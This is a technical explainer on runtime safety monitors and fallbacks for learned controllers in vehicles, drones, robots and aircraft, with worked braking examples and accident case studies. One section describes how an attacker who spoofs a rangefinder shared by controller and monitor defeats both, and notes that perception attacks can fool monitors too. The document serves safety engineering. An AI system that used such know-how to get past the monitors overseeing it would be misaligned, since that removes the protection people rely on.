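The same logic works for harms other than collisions. For a surveillance drone, the researchers included battery charge in the state and used an automatic landing as the fallback. The landing starts when the current charge, minus the most the drone could use in $2\Delta$ seconds, is less than the charge needed to land from its maximum height. A third monitor checked the planned routes for obstacles, after they deliberately put bugs into the route planner.

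They then simulated the drone for 104 hours in a city with no wind and only fixed, known obstacles. The fallbacks took over and avoided a potential failure 109 times, but the drone still crashed 34 times. In every crash, the monitor had ordered the switch, but the computer did not run the fallback soon enough for the drone to recover. Desai and colleagues believe that a real-time operating system, which guarantees when each program runs, would prevent such crashes. That is plausible, but the experiment did not test it. The drone crashed about every three hours despite a correct proof of safety, which is good evidence that the assumption about timing deserves as much checking as the mathematics.

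### Control barrier functions

Simplex replaces a slightly excessive command with the fallback's full response. In the example, a proposal to accelerate at 2 m/s² becomes braking at 4 m/s². The monitor may return control a moment later, and the machine can then alternate between the two controllers. Hobbs and colleagues call this chatter and note that it can wear out actuators and make the ride unpleasant.

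A control barrier function allows a gentler correction. It is a function $h$ of the state that is positive inside the safe set, zero on its boundary and negative outside. For the braking vehicle, the spare distance will do:

$$h(d,v) = d - \frac{v^2}{8}$$

The method applies to systems whose motion depends linearly on the action, which engineers write as $\dot{x} = a(x) + B(x)u$, where the dot means the rate of change over time. The executed action must satisfy

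$$\dot{h}(x,u) = \nabla h(x)\cdot\big(a(x) + B(x)u\big) \;\ge\; -\alpha(h(x))$$

where $\alpha$ is a strictly increasing function with $\alpha(0) = 0$. On the boundary, $h$ is zero, so the condition forbids $h$ to fall any further and the system cannot cross. Deep inside the safe set, $h$ may fall quickly. In between, the permitted rate shrinks as the boundary comes nearer. With the common choice $\alpha(h) = \gamma h$, $h$ can never fall below $h(0)e^{-\gamma t}$, so a system that starts inside the set stays inside.

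In each cycle, the filter looks for the permitted action closest to the learned controller's proposal $u_L$:

$$\min_{u \in U}\; \lVert u - u_L\rVert^2 \quad\text{subject to}\quad \nabla h(x)\cdot\big(a(x)+B(x)u\big) + \alpha(h(x)) \ge 0$$

If the actuator limits are also linear, this is a quadratic program, which minimises a quadratic objective subject to linear constraints. Standard software solves small quadratic programs quickly and finds a solution whenever one exists. If the proposal already satisfies the condition, it passes unchanged.

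For the vehicle, $\dot h = -v(1 + u/4)$, and the condition becomes

$$u \le 4\left(\frac{\gamma h}{v} - 1\right)$$

At 9 m and 8 m/s, $h$ is 1 metre. With $\gamma = 1$ per second, the filter requires braking at 3.5 m/s² or harder, although the vehicle could safely have coasted for another step. The filter would have begun slowing a coasting vehicle gently 16 metres from the wall. With $\gamma = 10$, the filter still lets the vehicle coast at 9 m and only reduces a proposed acceleration from 2 m/s² to 1 m/s². A larger $\gamma$ therefore makes the filter intervene later and brake harder.

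The second setting allows slightly too much acceleration, because the guarantee assumes that the action can change continuously and this vehicle holds each command for 0.1 seconds. After accelerating at 1 m/s² for that long, it is 8.195 m from the wall and needs 8.201 m to stop, so it has left the safe set by about six millimetres. Checking the state at the end of the step, as the Simplex monitor does, would limit the acceleration to roughly 0.97 m/s². To correct this, engineers can use a smaller $\gamma$, add a margin to $h$, or use a discrete-time version of the theory.

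An $h$ that describes the failure correctly can still be useless as a barrier function. If $h = d$, the distance itself, then $\dot h = -v$, which does not contain the action, so the quadratic program has nothing to adjust. Hobbs and colleagues warn about this case and point to extensions that use higher derivatives. The brakes may also be too weak to meet the condition in some states, which leaves the program with no solution just when the vehicle needs one. *Backup-Based Safety Filters* (Kim, Menon and colleagues, 2026) identifies finding an $h$ that works within the limits of the actuators as the main difficulty of the method. If the engineers have found one, and the program is solved in time, the system stays in the safe set and, in principle, needs no separate fallback. In practice it should still have one. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of learned systems that act in the physical world,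 lists a fallback for failed optimisation among the requirements of a safety filter.

### Hamilton-Jacobi reachability

Both methods so far leave the engineers to find a safe set, and the set they find may be much smaller than it needs to be. Hamilton-Jacobi reachability computes the largest one. Let $\ell(x)$ measure how far a state is from failure, with negative values for states in the failure set. The value function gives the smallest margin that the system will ever have if it acts as well as possible from now on:

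$$V(x) = \max_{u_0,u_1,\dots}\; \min_{k \ge 0}\; \ell(x_k)$$

The largest safe set consists of the states with $V(x) \ge 0$. For the vehicle, $\ell$ is the distance to the wall. Its best action is to brake fully, so $V = d - v^2/8$, which is the barrier function from above. The value is 1 m at a distance of 9 m and a speed of 8 m/s. It would be 0.2 m after a step of coasting and −0.215 m after a step of acceleration, so the monitor again permits coasting and rules out acceleration.

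Most machines have no such formula, so a computer works the values out on a grid of states. It starts with $V_0 = \ell$ and repeats

$$V_{j+1}(x) = \min\Big\{\ell(x),\; \max_{u \in U} V_j\big(f(x,u)\big)\Big\}$$

until the values stop changing. After $j$ rounds, a value of zero or more means only that the system can avoid failure for $j$ steps. Stopping the computation early is therefore dangerous, because it leaves doomed states in the supposed safe set. In continuous time the recursion becomes a partial differential equation, the Hamilton-Jacobi equation that the method is named after.

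The computation can include disturbances such as gusts of wind or the movements of other people. An imagined opponent responds to each action with the worst disturbance within stated limits, so the computation takes the minimum over disturbances for each action, then the maximum over actions. *Human-AI Safety* traces this approach to the theory of dynamic games from the 1950s. The result holds for every disturbance within the limits, but wider limits can shrink the safe set. If the limits allow a pedestrian to run in any direction at any moment, the safe set for a vehicle on a narrow street can be nearly empty at normal speeds.

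Once the values are computed, the filter is simple. *Physical AI* describes a filter that accepts the learned controller's commands in the interior of the safe set and switches at the boundary to a safety controller, which takes the action with the highest value. No monitor with the same model can give the learned controller more freedom without losing the safety guarantee.

The drawback is the size of the grid. With 100 points for each state variable, the braking vehicle needs 10,000 values. A robot moving on a plane has two position and two velocity coordinates, so it needs 100 million, which a laptop can store. Kim and colleagues computed the largest safe set for such a robot and compared other filters against it. Their model of a car on a motorway has eight state variables, including yaw rate and sideslip. At the same resolution, its grid would have $10^{16}$ points and fill about 80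 million gigabytes. Coarser grids and approximations help, but they give up some of the precision that makes the method attractive. *Safety with Agency* (2025), which develops a filter for racing drivers, also notes that safety filters become hard to build for systems with many state variables and complex dynamics. The grid also has to be recomputed if the road layout or the machine changes.

### Simulating the fallback before each action

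A monitor only has to determine whether one particular next state is in the safe set, which it can do by simulation, without computing the whole set. Engineers choose a fallback and a small set of states in which the system can remain without harm. For ground vehicles, this usually means standing still in a safe place. An aeroplane cannot stop in the air, so it might circle, and a spacecraft might enter a safe orbit.

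In each cycle, the monitor predicts the state after the proposed action and simulates the fallback from there. It permits the action if the simulated system avoids every failure and ends in the harmless set. Otherwise, the fallback takes over. The induction proof applies unchanged, with $S$ now the set of states from which the simulation succeeds.

In the braking example, the monitor checks actions by simulation, so the engineers never had to write down $d \ge v^2/8$. After one step of acceleration, the simulated vehicle ends up 21.5 centimetres past the face of the wall, so the monitor blocks that action. After one step of coasting, the vehicle stops two seconds later, 20 centimetres short of the wall.

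The simulation must last long enough for the vehicle to reach the harmless set. If it covered only one second, with braking at 4 m/s², the monitor would reject every speed above 4 m/s, even on an empty road, because the vehicle could not stop within that second. A short horizon therefore makes this monitor too cautious, whereas it makes the popular design at the start of this section, which simulates the learned controller, too permissive.

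Errors in the model accumulate over long simulations. Hobbs and colleagues point out that engineers can shorten the simulation by computing a larger harmless set in advance. They also warn that a simulation checks only separate moments. At 8 m/s and one check every 0.1 seconds, the simulated vehicle moves 0.8 metres between checks and could pass through a lamp post without the monitor detecting the collision. Smaller time steps or a margin around each obstacle fix this.

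Model predictive shielding, the version just described, has a fixed fallback and either accepts or refuses each proposed action. Predictive safety filters instead search for a safe sequence of future actions, and can modify a proposal as well as refuse it. *A predictive safety filter for learning-based racing control* (2021) applies one to racing, where a car has to operate near its physical limits and a very cautious monitor would be of little use. If the search fails in some cycles, the system can still stay safe by following the last safe sequence it found until it reaches the harmless set. This is why, as Hobbs and colleagues explain, even an untrusted program such as a neural network can propose the sequence, provided the monitor checks it before relying on it.

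A third version combines simulation with a barrier function. The filter takes the smallest margin along the simulated fallback as $h$ and solves a quadratic program to keep $h$ from going negative. This gives the smooth corrections of the barrier method without a formula for the safe set, but the computer must also calculate how a small change in the present state would change the simulated path. In tests by Kim and colleagues on the eight-variable car, the filter took 27.9 milliseconds per cycle on average, compared with 2.6 for model predictive shielding, and both fit within the 50 milliseconds between decisions.

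Kim and colleagues favour a fourth version, called gatekeeper. It simulates the main controller for up to several seconds, then the fallback, and searches for the latest moment at which switching would still be safe. This can approve states that model predictive shielding rejects. In one test, a robot had to travel along a corridor that an obstacle repeatedly swept through, with a side pocket where the robot could hide. Gatekeeper let the robot leave the pocket and reach its goal, because a safe retreat would become possible again later. The other filters kept sending it back. Trying many switching times took about 11 milliseconds per cycle, or 1.3 when the computer tried them in parallel.

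For learned controllers, though, gatekeeper weakens the guarantee. Model predictive shielding needs only the action proposed now, but gatekeeper has to predict what the controller will do over the following seconds. It may approve a state from which the fallback would fail if it took over immediately, if it predicts that the controller will reach a better state first. Kim and colleagues treat the main controller as a known function of the state, so the prediction is sound in their setting. A network that steers by camera images is much harder to predict, and if it does something unexpected before reaching the better state, the fallback may be unable to keep the system safe.

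Miller and colleagues give a small example of the same choice. In one state, the fallback leads to failure, while the untrusted controller leads back to safety. A monitor that relies only on the fallback never lets the system enter that state, and so rules out a course of action that would have been safe. They present this as a loss of performance, which it is if the untrusted controller is predictable. But keeping the system out of that state is correct if the controller's proposals can be random or malicious.

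### Shields for finite models

Some safety rules, such as that a lift must not move with its doors open, have little to do with distances and speeds. Engineers can describe such a system as a finite list of states, with actions that lead from one to another, and compute the largest safe set exactly. Alshiekh and colleagues developed a monitor of this kind for reinforcement learning, in which a controller learns by trial and error, and called it a shield.

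The computer solves a game between the controller and its surroundings. It starts with all the states that are not failures and deletes every state in which each available action could lead, under some response of the surroundings, to a failure or a deleted state. Deleting states can leave other states without a safe action, so the computer repeats this step until there are no more states to delete. With finitely many states, this process must end, and the remaining states form the largest safe set. The shield then permits an action only if every possible response leads to a state in this set.

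In the first toy example from Miller and colleagues, the computer starts with a set containing the harmless state and the doomed state. It removes the doomed state because every action there leads to failure. The harmless state stays in the set because the fallback keeps the system there. The shield forbids the one action that leaves the harmless state.

While the system runs, the shield only looks up a list of permitted actions. Building that list takes a lot of computation and requires a model of the system, as Miller and colleagues note. Ten on-off variables make 1,024 states, and thirty make more than a billion. Engineers can also apply a shield to a moving machine by dividing its states into cells, such as steps of 10 centimetres and 0.1 m/s. A cell is then safe only if its worst point is safe, which for the vehicle is the point with the shortest distance and the highest speed. The guarantee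 covers the finite model, and it applies to the machine only if the model includes everything the machine and its surroundings can do.

### Choosing a construction

The choice of method usually depends mostly on the number of state variables. When there are few, engineers can compute the safe set before operation. As the number grows, they have to rely more on simulation while the machine runs. They can also combine methods, for example by deriving a barrier function from a reachability computation, or by requiring a simulated fallback to end inside a small Simplex set.

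| Construction | What engineers need first | Work in each cycle | Safe set it protects | Where it fits best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simplex, including SOTER | A trusted fallback and a set of states it never leaves | A prediction and a test of set membership; SOTER checks all reachable states | The set found for that fallback, often smaller than necessary | Machines with an obvious safe manoeuvre that can tolerate abrupt takeovers |
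| Control barrier function | A function $h$ that works within the actuators' limits | A small quadratic program | The states with $h \ge 0$ | Machines that need smooth corrections and have well-understood dynamics |
| Hamilton-Jacobi reachability | A model with few state variables and a long computation in advance | A lookup in a table | The largest safe set, apart from grid errors | Small systems, and checking how much room other methods give away |
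| Simulated fallback | A fallback, a harmless set to end in, and a fast, accurate simulator | A simulation of the whole escape, sometimes with an optimisation | The states from which the escape succeeds within the horizon | Complex machines and changing surroundings |
| Shield | A finite model of the system and its surroundings | A lookup of permitted actions | The largest safe set of the finite model | Operating modes, interlocks and other discrete decisions |

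## Checking the sensors and the model on which the monitor depends

The proof that a monitored system never fails assumes a correct measurement of the state and a correct model of the system. If either is wrong, a vehicle can crash even when its monitor runs its algorithm correctly.

Suppose a vehicle is coasting towards an obstacle at 8 m/s, and its monitor assumes that the brakes deliver 4 m/s². The monitor lets the vehicle coast until it is 8 metres away, then brakes fully. If the brakes really deliver $b$, and the real distance when braking starts is $d$, the vehicle reaches the obstacle at

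$$v_{\text{impact}} = \sqrt{v^2 - 2bd}$$

On a wet road $b$ might be 3 m/s². The impact speed is then $\sqrt{64 - 2\times3\times8} = 4$ m/s. Brakes a quarter weaker than the monitor assumes leave the vehicle with a quarter of its kinetic energy, and therefore half its speed, because kinetic energy is proportional to the square of speed. If the brakes work as assumed but the distance sensor reads 1 metre too much, braking starts at 7 metres and the vehicle hits the obstacle at about 2.8 m/s. A speedometer that shows 7.5 m/s instead of 8 has almost the same effect.

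| Error | Real distance when braking starts | Real braking | Impact speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8 m | 4 m/s² | 0 |
| Brakes weaker than assumed | 8 m | 3 m/s² | 4.0 m/s |
| Distance reading 1 m too high | 7 m | 4 m/s² | 2.8 m/s |
| Speed reading 0.5 m/s too low | 7.03 m | 4 m/s² | 2.8 m/s |
| Weak brakes and distance reading 1 m too high | 7 m | 3 m/s² | 4.7 m/s |

### Margins and what they cost

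If engineers know how large the errors can get, they can design the monitor for the worst case. Let $\hat d$ and $\hat v$ be the measured distance and speed, $e_d$ and $e_v$ the largest errors in them, and $b_{\min}$ the weakest braking that the vehicle will ever have. The monitor then keeps the vehicle in states where

$$\hat d - e_d \;\ge\; \frac{(\hat v + e_v)^2}{2\,b_{\min}}$$

If the distance reading can be off by up to 1 metre, the speedometer is exact and the brakes deliver at least 3 m/s², the monitor has to brake at 11.7 metres instead of 8. If the speedometer can also be off by 0.5 m/s, the monitor has to brake at 13 metres.

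The induction proof works again if the monitor permits an action only when it leads to a state in the safe set from every state that fits the readings, under every motion within the model's error bounds. The fallback also needs a single action that works for all of those states. Full braking in a straight line meets this condition, because it is the best response at any distance. Swerving may not, because if the sensors detect an obstacle but cannot establish whether it is to the left or the right, swerving either way could be wrong.

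Margins make the safe set smaller. On a street where parked vans hide pedestrians until they are 8 metres from the vehicle, a vehicle with exact readings and 4 m/s² of braking could drive at 8 m/s, ignoring reaction time. With the 1-metre distance error and 3 m/s² of braking, its limit is 6.5 m/s. If the engineers also want to cover ice, on which it might brake at only 1 m/s², the limit drops to 3.7 m/s, and the vehicle must drive that slowly even when the road is dry.

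### When the machine changes

Stolz, Lüntzel and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping Shielded Data-Driven Controllers Safe Under System Evolution via Model Consistency*, make the same objection to relying on margins alone. Error bounds must be tight to keep the monitor from becoming too cautious, and tight bounds cannot cover large changes such as a redesign or heavy wear. The alternative is to update the monitor's model whenever the machine changes.

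They tested this in simulation on a unicycle robot, a simple model of a vehicle that can accelerate, brake and turn but cannot move sideways. The robot had to reach a goal without hitting any of ten circular obstacles placed at random. A safety filter, which they call a shield, enforced one control barrier function per obstacle:

$$h_i = \text{distance to obstacle } i \;-\; \frac{m\,v_i^2}{2F_b}$$

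Here $m$ is the robot's mass, $F_b$ its maximum braking force and $v_i$ its speed towards the obstacle. The maximum deceleration is $F_b/m$, so $h_i$ is the spare distance from the braking example. The researchers trained five policies by reinforcement learning with a mass of 1 and braking and accelerating forces of 2. They then varied the mass from 0.4 to 1.6 and each force from 0.5 to 3.5, and ran every policy for 100 episodes in each configuration.

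While the shield still used the old values, the robot had collisions, mainly when its braking force was low or its mass was high. At the lowest braking force, it needed four times the stopping distance that the shield assumed. Once the shield used the new values, the collisions stopped in every configuration, although the policies had not changed. The updated shield intervened more often when braking was weak. When braking was strong, it restricted the policies less, and the robot reached its goal more often.

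Stolz and colleagues also tried updating the policies, either with brief extra training or by retraining them from scratch. Both methods improved performance when the accelerating force was high but had little effect in many other configurations. They attribute the small effect partly to the robot's simplicity, and expect retraining to matter more for complex machines and for controllers that work near their limits. Still, the result supports the case for tolerating an unreliable learned controller, because in this experiment an outdated policy at most reduced performance, whereas an outdated shield led to collisions.

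The experiment does not address how changes in the robot or its surroundings would be detected. The simulation gave the shield the exact new mass and braking force, and the robot's motion had no random disturbances. The method is designed for known changes, such as a new brake that engineers have entered in the design documents. Those documents would not record that the brake pads had recently worn out or that it had just started raining.

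In *Confidence Monitoring and Composition for Dynamic Assurance of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems*, Ruchkin, Cleaveland and colleagues propose checking the assumptions behind a safety proof while the machine runs. Their example is an underwater vehicle that follows a pipeline and avoids obstacles, using one sonar pointed ahead and another pointed sideways. The proof's assumptions include that the vehicle responds to commands as the model predicts, that distance errors stay within a bound, and that the obstacle detector neither misses obstacles nor reports false ones. A strong current can break the first assumption, and murky water can break the other two. A separate program for each component would estimate the probability that the component's assumptions still hold.

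Some broken assumptions matter only in certain situations. Once the vehicle has detected an obstacle, for instance, the assumption about missed obstacles is irrelevant to that obstacle. Ruchkin and colleagues therefore combine the estimates with a logical formula that includes only the assumptions relevant to the current situation. (The printed formula swaps missed and false detections, but their explanation of it is clear.) If the combined confidence is low, the proof no longer gives any reason to think the vehicle is safe, though it may not be in danger.

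This was a position paper, and much of the method was still to be built. The difficulty of such checks varies a lot. A parcel vehicle can compare how fast it slows down with the model's prediction each time it brakes. But gentle braking may go as predicted on a road where hard braking would make the wheels slide, so ordinary driving does not reveal how hard the vehicle can brake, which is the number the monitor needs. An operator could have the vehicle brake hard on an empty stretch at the start of each trip, which would catch worn brake pads but not a patch of ice two streets later.

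### Monitors that depend on learned perception

All of these remedies require some bound on the error. The maker of a laser rangefinder can usually provide one for stated conditions. But a neural network that finds pedestrians in camera images can miss a pedestrian altogether, and then the monitor has no distance to add a margin to.

*Models are Central to AI Assurance* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) treats the monitor's dependence on a model as the central problem with autonomous vehicles. Bloomfield and Rushby argue that any system that acts on the world needs a model of it to predict what its actions will do. In a simple control system, engineers write the model down as equations and sensors supply the values directly. A self-driving car has to build much of its model as it drives, including the layout of the road and the positions of other people, using learned perception. Engineers can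 build the monitor by traditional methods and verify it to a high standard. But the monitor checks each action by simulating it in the model, so if the model lacks a pedestrian, the monitor will approve driving through the place where the pedestrian is standing.

They see no way to provide strong assurance that the learned perception is accurate, because engineers cannot analyse a large network and can test only a fraction of the possible inputs. Engineers must therefore either base the monitor on a different, simpler model or find a way to make the main model trustworthy.

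Automatic emergency braking is an example of the simpler model. A radar measures the distance to whatever is ahead, and a conventional controller brakes according to equations for the vehicle's motion. Engineers can provide strong assurance for such a guard within narrow limits, such as forward collisions on highways below 80 mph. Bloomfield and Rushby acknowledge that it protects against nothing else, that it may brake hard when a gentler response would do, and that unnecessary braking can cause a rear-end collision.

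In their survey *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions*, Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues (2024) are more doubtful about simple sensors. A laser cannot distinguish a pedestrian from a moving car, but the vehicle must stop for the pedestrian and only needs to slow down a little behind the car. A monitor that stops for both would greatly reduce the vehicle's availability. Camera pixels contain the missing information, but no simple rule can extract it. They conclude that engineers have to monitor the perception network itself.

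Which side is right depends largely on speed. With the margins from the braking example (1 metre of distance error and 3 m/s² of braking), a parcel vehicle at 15 km/h has to stop for objects within about 4 metres. It can stop for a person, a dustbin or a cardboard box alike and lose only some time. A car at 80 km/h needs about 83 metres, and there is nearly always something within that distance ahead of it. A monitor that uses no machine learning is therefore probably practical for a slow vehicle, but probably not for a fast one in traffic.

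For faster vehicles, Bloomfield and Rushby suggest adding a layer between the main system and the emergency braking system. In their example, the main system classifies an object ahead as a cardboard box and prepares to drive over it. Without the extra layer, the emergency system would brake hard at the last moment. An intermediate system with its own, simpler learned model would classify the object as a possible hazard much earlier and change lanes. Nobody can prove this layer correct either, but it only has to reduce how often the emergency system acts, not guarantee safety. For this to work, the two learned models must fail on different occasions, and Bloomfield and Rushby note that it is difficult to show how much this difference helps in any particular case.

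To make the main model trustworthy, they recommend reversing the usual direction of perception, which runs from images to objects. The system would use its current model of the street to predict what the sensors should register next, and correct the model when the prediction is wrong. A large mismatch would act as a warning and trigger a slower, more careful analysis. They present this as a long-term aim and do not report a test.

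### Detecting when a perception network is wrong

Ferreira and colleagues classify the inputs that can cause a perception network to fail. Some are ordinary images, since even the best networks make mistakes on data similar to their training data. Others contain something the network has no category for, such as a dog on the road when the training labels did not include dogs. Fog, darkness or a faulty camera can degrade the image. Familiar objects can appear in unfamiliar forms, such as pedestrians in winter coats when the network was trained on summer pictures. An attacker can also alter the scene deliberately.

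The methods for detecting these failures differ in where they look:

- Some compare the camera image with the training data. An autoencoder, for instance, is a network that compresses an image and reconstructs it. It does this badly for images unlike those it was trained on, so a large reconstruction error suggests an unfamiliar scene.
- Others record which internal units of the perception network respond to training images, and raise an alarm when a new image produces a different pattern.
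- The simplest use the confidence score that the network gives with each answer. These scores are often high when the answer is wrong.
- A popular way to get a better estimate is to run the network several times with some of its units randomly switched off. If the answers vary a lot, the network is uncertain.

The survey reaches no firm conclusion about how well any of these methods work. Researchers evaluate them in different ways and get conflicting results. When Ferreira and others retested several methods in an earlier study, the results were unsatisfactory, although the original papers had reported good ones. Methods that give provably accurate estimates of uncertainty are too slow for a moving vehicle.

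Much of this research also tests for the wrong thing, namely whether an input is out-of-distribution (unlike the training data). Ferreira and colleagues point out that unfamiliar inputs can be harmless and familiar ones can produce errors. Yang, Dutta and colleagues (2025) likewise conclude that detecting out-of-distribution data is of limited use for monitoring safety. Even an error may not make the system unsafe. *System Safety Monitoring of Learned Components Using Temporal Metric Forecasting* (Sharifi, Stocco and Briand, 2024) gives the example of a car that mistakes a horse-drawn carriage for a truck but still keeps a safe distance from it.

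Sharifi and colleagues therefore predict the harm an error could cause instead of the error itself. In one of their test cases, a simulated aircraft uses a camera and a perception network to taxi along a runway, and must stay within 5 metres of the centreline. A second network forecasts the aircraft's distance from the line over the next few moments, using the perception network's recent outputs, the operating conditions and the aircraft's recent distance from the line. The forecast is a range of distances, and the monitor acts on the high end of that range. They found the forecasts accurate and fast enough to be useful. But this monitor is itself a learned network, so it raises the same assurance problem as the component it checks. It also needs the aircraft's actual distance from the line, which in their setup comes from GPS.

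### Several sensors on a taxiing aircraft

If GPS can provide the aircraft's distance from the centreline, a conventional monitor can use it directly. Collins Aerospace, an American aerospace supplier, did this with university and industry partners in a demonstration built on Boeing's Deep Taxi platform. As Cofer (2020), in *Run-Time Assurance Architecture for Learning-Enabled Systems*, describes it, a neural network estimated the position of the centreline from camera images to guide the steering. Three monitors estimated the aircraft's distance from the line by conventional means:

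- The GPS monitor added up the aircraft's velocity over time. It was normally the preferred one.
- A computer-vision monitor found the painted line by detecting edges and patterns. It took over when GPS was unavailable or less accurate, and also corrected the GPS monitor's position.
- The inertial monitor added up measured accelerations, starting from the best estimate of the other two. It was the last resort, since small errors in acceleration build up quickly.

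A selector continually chose the monitor with the highest estimated confidence, and a second program ordered the aircraft to continue normally, slow down or halt. Slowing shortened the stopping distance and gave the network and the monitors time to improve their estimates, which avoided some unnecessary stops on the runway. The team generated these two programs from formal specifications, together with proofs that they were correct. A fourth monitor checked whether the camera images resembled the training data, but its only role was to help the aircraft resume after slowing or halting.

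To produce a bad controller, the team trained the network only on morning images and ran it at four in the afternoon, or trained it on afternoon images and ran it at noon. In both cases, the monitors intervened to keep the aircraft safe. Cofer does not report the number of runs, so the demonstration shows that the design can work, but not how often it would fail.

The three monitors are also not fully independent. The vision monitor corrects the GPS monitor, and either can provide the starting point for the inertial one. If the vision monitor mistakes a different painted line for the centreline, its error can spread to the other two, and all three will then give the same wrong position. A check of the design would have to include this path as well as the failure of each sensor separately.

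The aircraft had another advantage that a parcel vehicle lacks. The harm to prevent was leaving the pavement, which is mapped in a database, so the monitors only had to work out where the aircraft was. GPS cannot detect a child or a baggage cart, so a collision monitor needs a sensor that detects objects directly. Where radar or laser is not enough, the problem of learned perception returns. In *Next Steps for Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023), Cofer calls perception the hardest kind of learned function to verify, and expects complex vision networks to remain a challenge in applications that need the highest levels of assurance.

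### Attacks on a shared sensor

A sticker on a road sign may fool the learned controller, but a monitor with its own radar still measures the distance correctly and brakes. If the controller and the monitor depend on the same rangefinder, however, an attacker who makes it read 10 metres too much defeats both. The learned controller keeps driving at 8 m/s because the way seems clear. The monitor brakes only when the reading falls to 8 metres, which would happen 2 metres past the obstacle. The vehicle hits the obstacle at full speed, and its log shows no intervention. Both programs worked correctly, so neither more training nor a better proof would have prevented the crash.

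A margin designed for ordinary sensor noise gives little protection against an attacker, who can choose the size and timing of the error. Adding software that uses the same camera also has limits. Ferreira and colleagues warn that attacks designed to fool a perception network are likely to fool general-purpose monitors of that network too. A different kind of algorithm may resist a pattern tailored to the perception network, but it cannot detect a pedestrian who is missing from the image.

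Separate sensors of different types are a better defence, since an attacker has to deceive all of them simultaneously and consistently. The monitor then needs a rule for when they disagree. If the parcel vehicle brakes whenever either its radar or its camera indicates an obstacle, an attacker who wants to cause a collision must fool both, but one who only wants to stop the vehicle needs to fool just one. An unneeded stop is a nuisance on a residential street and dangerous on a level crossing. Dirt, glare and heavy rain can have the same effects as an attack, so the risk estimate depends on how often the sensors fail together, even when nobody is attacking.

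### Two protective functions that acted on false data

In the cases discussed so far, false data made the monitor act too late or not at all. Two aviation accident investigations describe automatic functions that acted when they should not have, though neither involved a learned controller. Both concerned the angle of attack, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. If this angle gets too large, the wing stalls, so an automatic function that lowers the nose can protect the aircraft.

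*In-flight upset* (2011), the Australian Transport Safety Bureau's final report, covers Qantas Flight 72. On 7 October 2008, this Airbus A330 was cruising at 37,000 feet when one of its three air data units began to send brief false values, or spikes. The other two units worked normally throughout the flight. Two minutes later, the flight control computers responded to false angle-of-attack values by pitching the nose down. The command lasted less than two seconds, but it threw almost everyone not wearing a seat belt against the ceiling. At least 110 of the 303 passengers and nine of the twelve crew were injured, twelve of them seriously. A second, milder pitch-down followed less than three minutes after the first.

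The designers had anticipated a faulty sensor. The computers compared the three angle-of-attack values and normally used the average of the first two. If one of those two differed significantly from the others, the computers used a stored earlier value for 1.2 seconds. This worked well for single spikes, but not for several spikes from one unit 1.2 seconds apart. Peer reviews, safety assessments, simulations and tests had all missed the flaw. The ATSB knew of no other case in over 28 million flight hours on this family of aircraft, and Airbus later redesigned the algorithm.

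On the Boeing 737 MAX, an automatic system, MCAS, could push the nose down based on a single angle-of-attack sensor. According to AP's *Lion Air crash report points to Boeing, pilots, maintenance* (2019), Indonesian investigators found that this sensor gave false information on Lion Air Flight 610, which crashed in October 2018, killing 189 people. Five months later, a similar malfunction led to a crash in Ethiopia that killed 157, and authorities then grounded the aircraft worldwide.

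Cranfield University's *Lion Air Flight 610* (2019) says the Indonesian report lists nine contributing factors, so the single sensor does not fully explain the crash. According to AVweb's *Lion Air*, maintenance staff had not detected that the sensor was miscalibrated, and the pilots had inadequate documentation. The design also relied on the pilots to correct a malfunction. AirlineRatings' *Lion Air MAX report finds Boeing, airline, pilots contributed to tragedy* reports that Boeing followed official guidance in assuming the pilots would respond within three seconds, but the Lion Air crew took longer, and Boeing had not examined repeated false activations in the simulator. The assumed response time was part of the safety model, as a braking figure is, and it was wrong in the same way.

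These accidents show that a simple, conventional function can cause serious harm when its input is false, even after engineers and regulators have scrutinised it, but they do not show how often the monitor of a learned controller will fail. Redundant sensors seem to help a great deal, but the Qantas case shows that the rule for combining their readings needs as much testing as the sensors, including tests with intermittent faults. A false alarm is also more dangerous in an aeroplane than in the braking example, where it usually delays the parcel vehicle by a few seconds. An aeroplane that lowers its nose unnecessarily can injure or kill the people on board, so its designers cannot make the function safer simply by having it intervene earlier and more often.

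## Choosing the fallback and setting when it takes over

When a monitor rejects a command, a fallback controller has to supply another. How hard that controller is to build depends mainly on whether the machine can stop safely. A robot in a cage can stop at any time, but a road vehicle can stop safely only in some places, and an airliner cannot stop until it has landed.

### Whether the machine can stop

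An industrial robot that welds car bodies behind a fence has the easiest fallback. If someone opens the gate, a switch cuts the power to the motors, and spring-loaded brakes clamp the joints. A power cut has the same effect, so many faults also stop the robot. The gate only has to be far enough away that the arm stops before anyone can reach it. If the arm needs half a second to stop and people walk at 1.6 m/s, someone coming through the gate covers 0.8 metres in that time, so the arm must never reach within 0.8 metres of the gate. If a learned controller then triggers ten stops a day, the factory loses some production but nobody is injured. The exception is an arm that locks while it is pressing someone against the fence, because the brakes will hold it there.

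A road vehicle needs a fallback that takes account of where it is. Braking to a halt is fine on a quiet street but dangerous on a level crossing. The industry term for the state the vehicle should end up in is "minimal risk condition". Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, points out that this only means a stable stop that reduces the risk of a crash, and the remaining risk need not be minimal. If the vehicle has to pull over first, its fallback must steer through traffic for several seconds, which requires working perception.

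Robotaxis run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, caused problems by stopping in the wrong places. According to Koopman, numerous incidents in San Francisco, including interference with emergency crews, had caused tension with the city before October 2023. He cites a Los Angeles Times report from that August about a long line of Cruise vehicles at a standstill in North Beach. A stop that is harmless for one vehicle can close a street when ten vehicles make it together, and an ambulance may be stuck behind them. Cruise had staff in the city to recover disabled vehicles, but they took 10 to 15 minutes to reach the crash described below, which is too long for a blocked ambulance on its way to a cardiac arrest.

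An airliner in flight must be fail-operational, meaning it must keep working after a fault because stopping is dangerous. Some fallbacks need to act only briefly, like the automatic pull-up that keeps certain fighter aircraft from hitting the ground and then returns control to the pilot. But if the learned controller has failed permanently, the fallback must fly the aircraft to a runway and land it.

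Suppose the learned controller fails on one flight in 100, on average two hours from a runway, and the airline will accept one crash from this cause in 100 million flights (all illustrative figures). If $\lambda$ is the fallback's failure rate per hour, then

$$0.01 \times 2\lambda \le 10^{-8}, \quad\text{so}\quad \lambda \le 5\times 10^{-7}$$

The fallback may fail at most once in two million hours of flying. The reliability requirement now falls on the fallback instead of the learned controller, but how strict that requirement is still depends on how often the learned controller fails. If the controller fails on one flight in ten, the fallback may fail at most once in 20 million hours. This calculation assumes that the two fail independently, which is wrong if ice on a shared sensor disables both.

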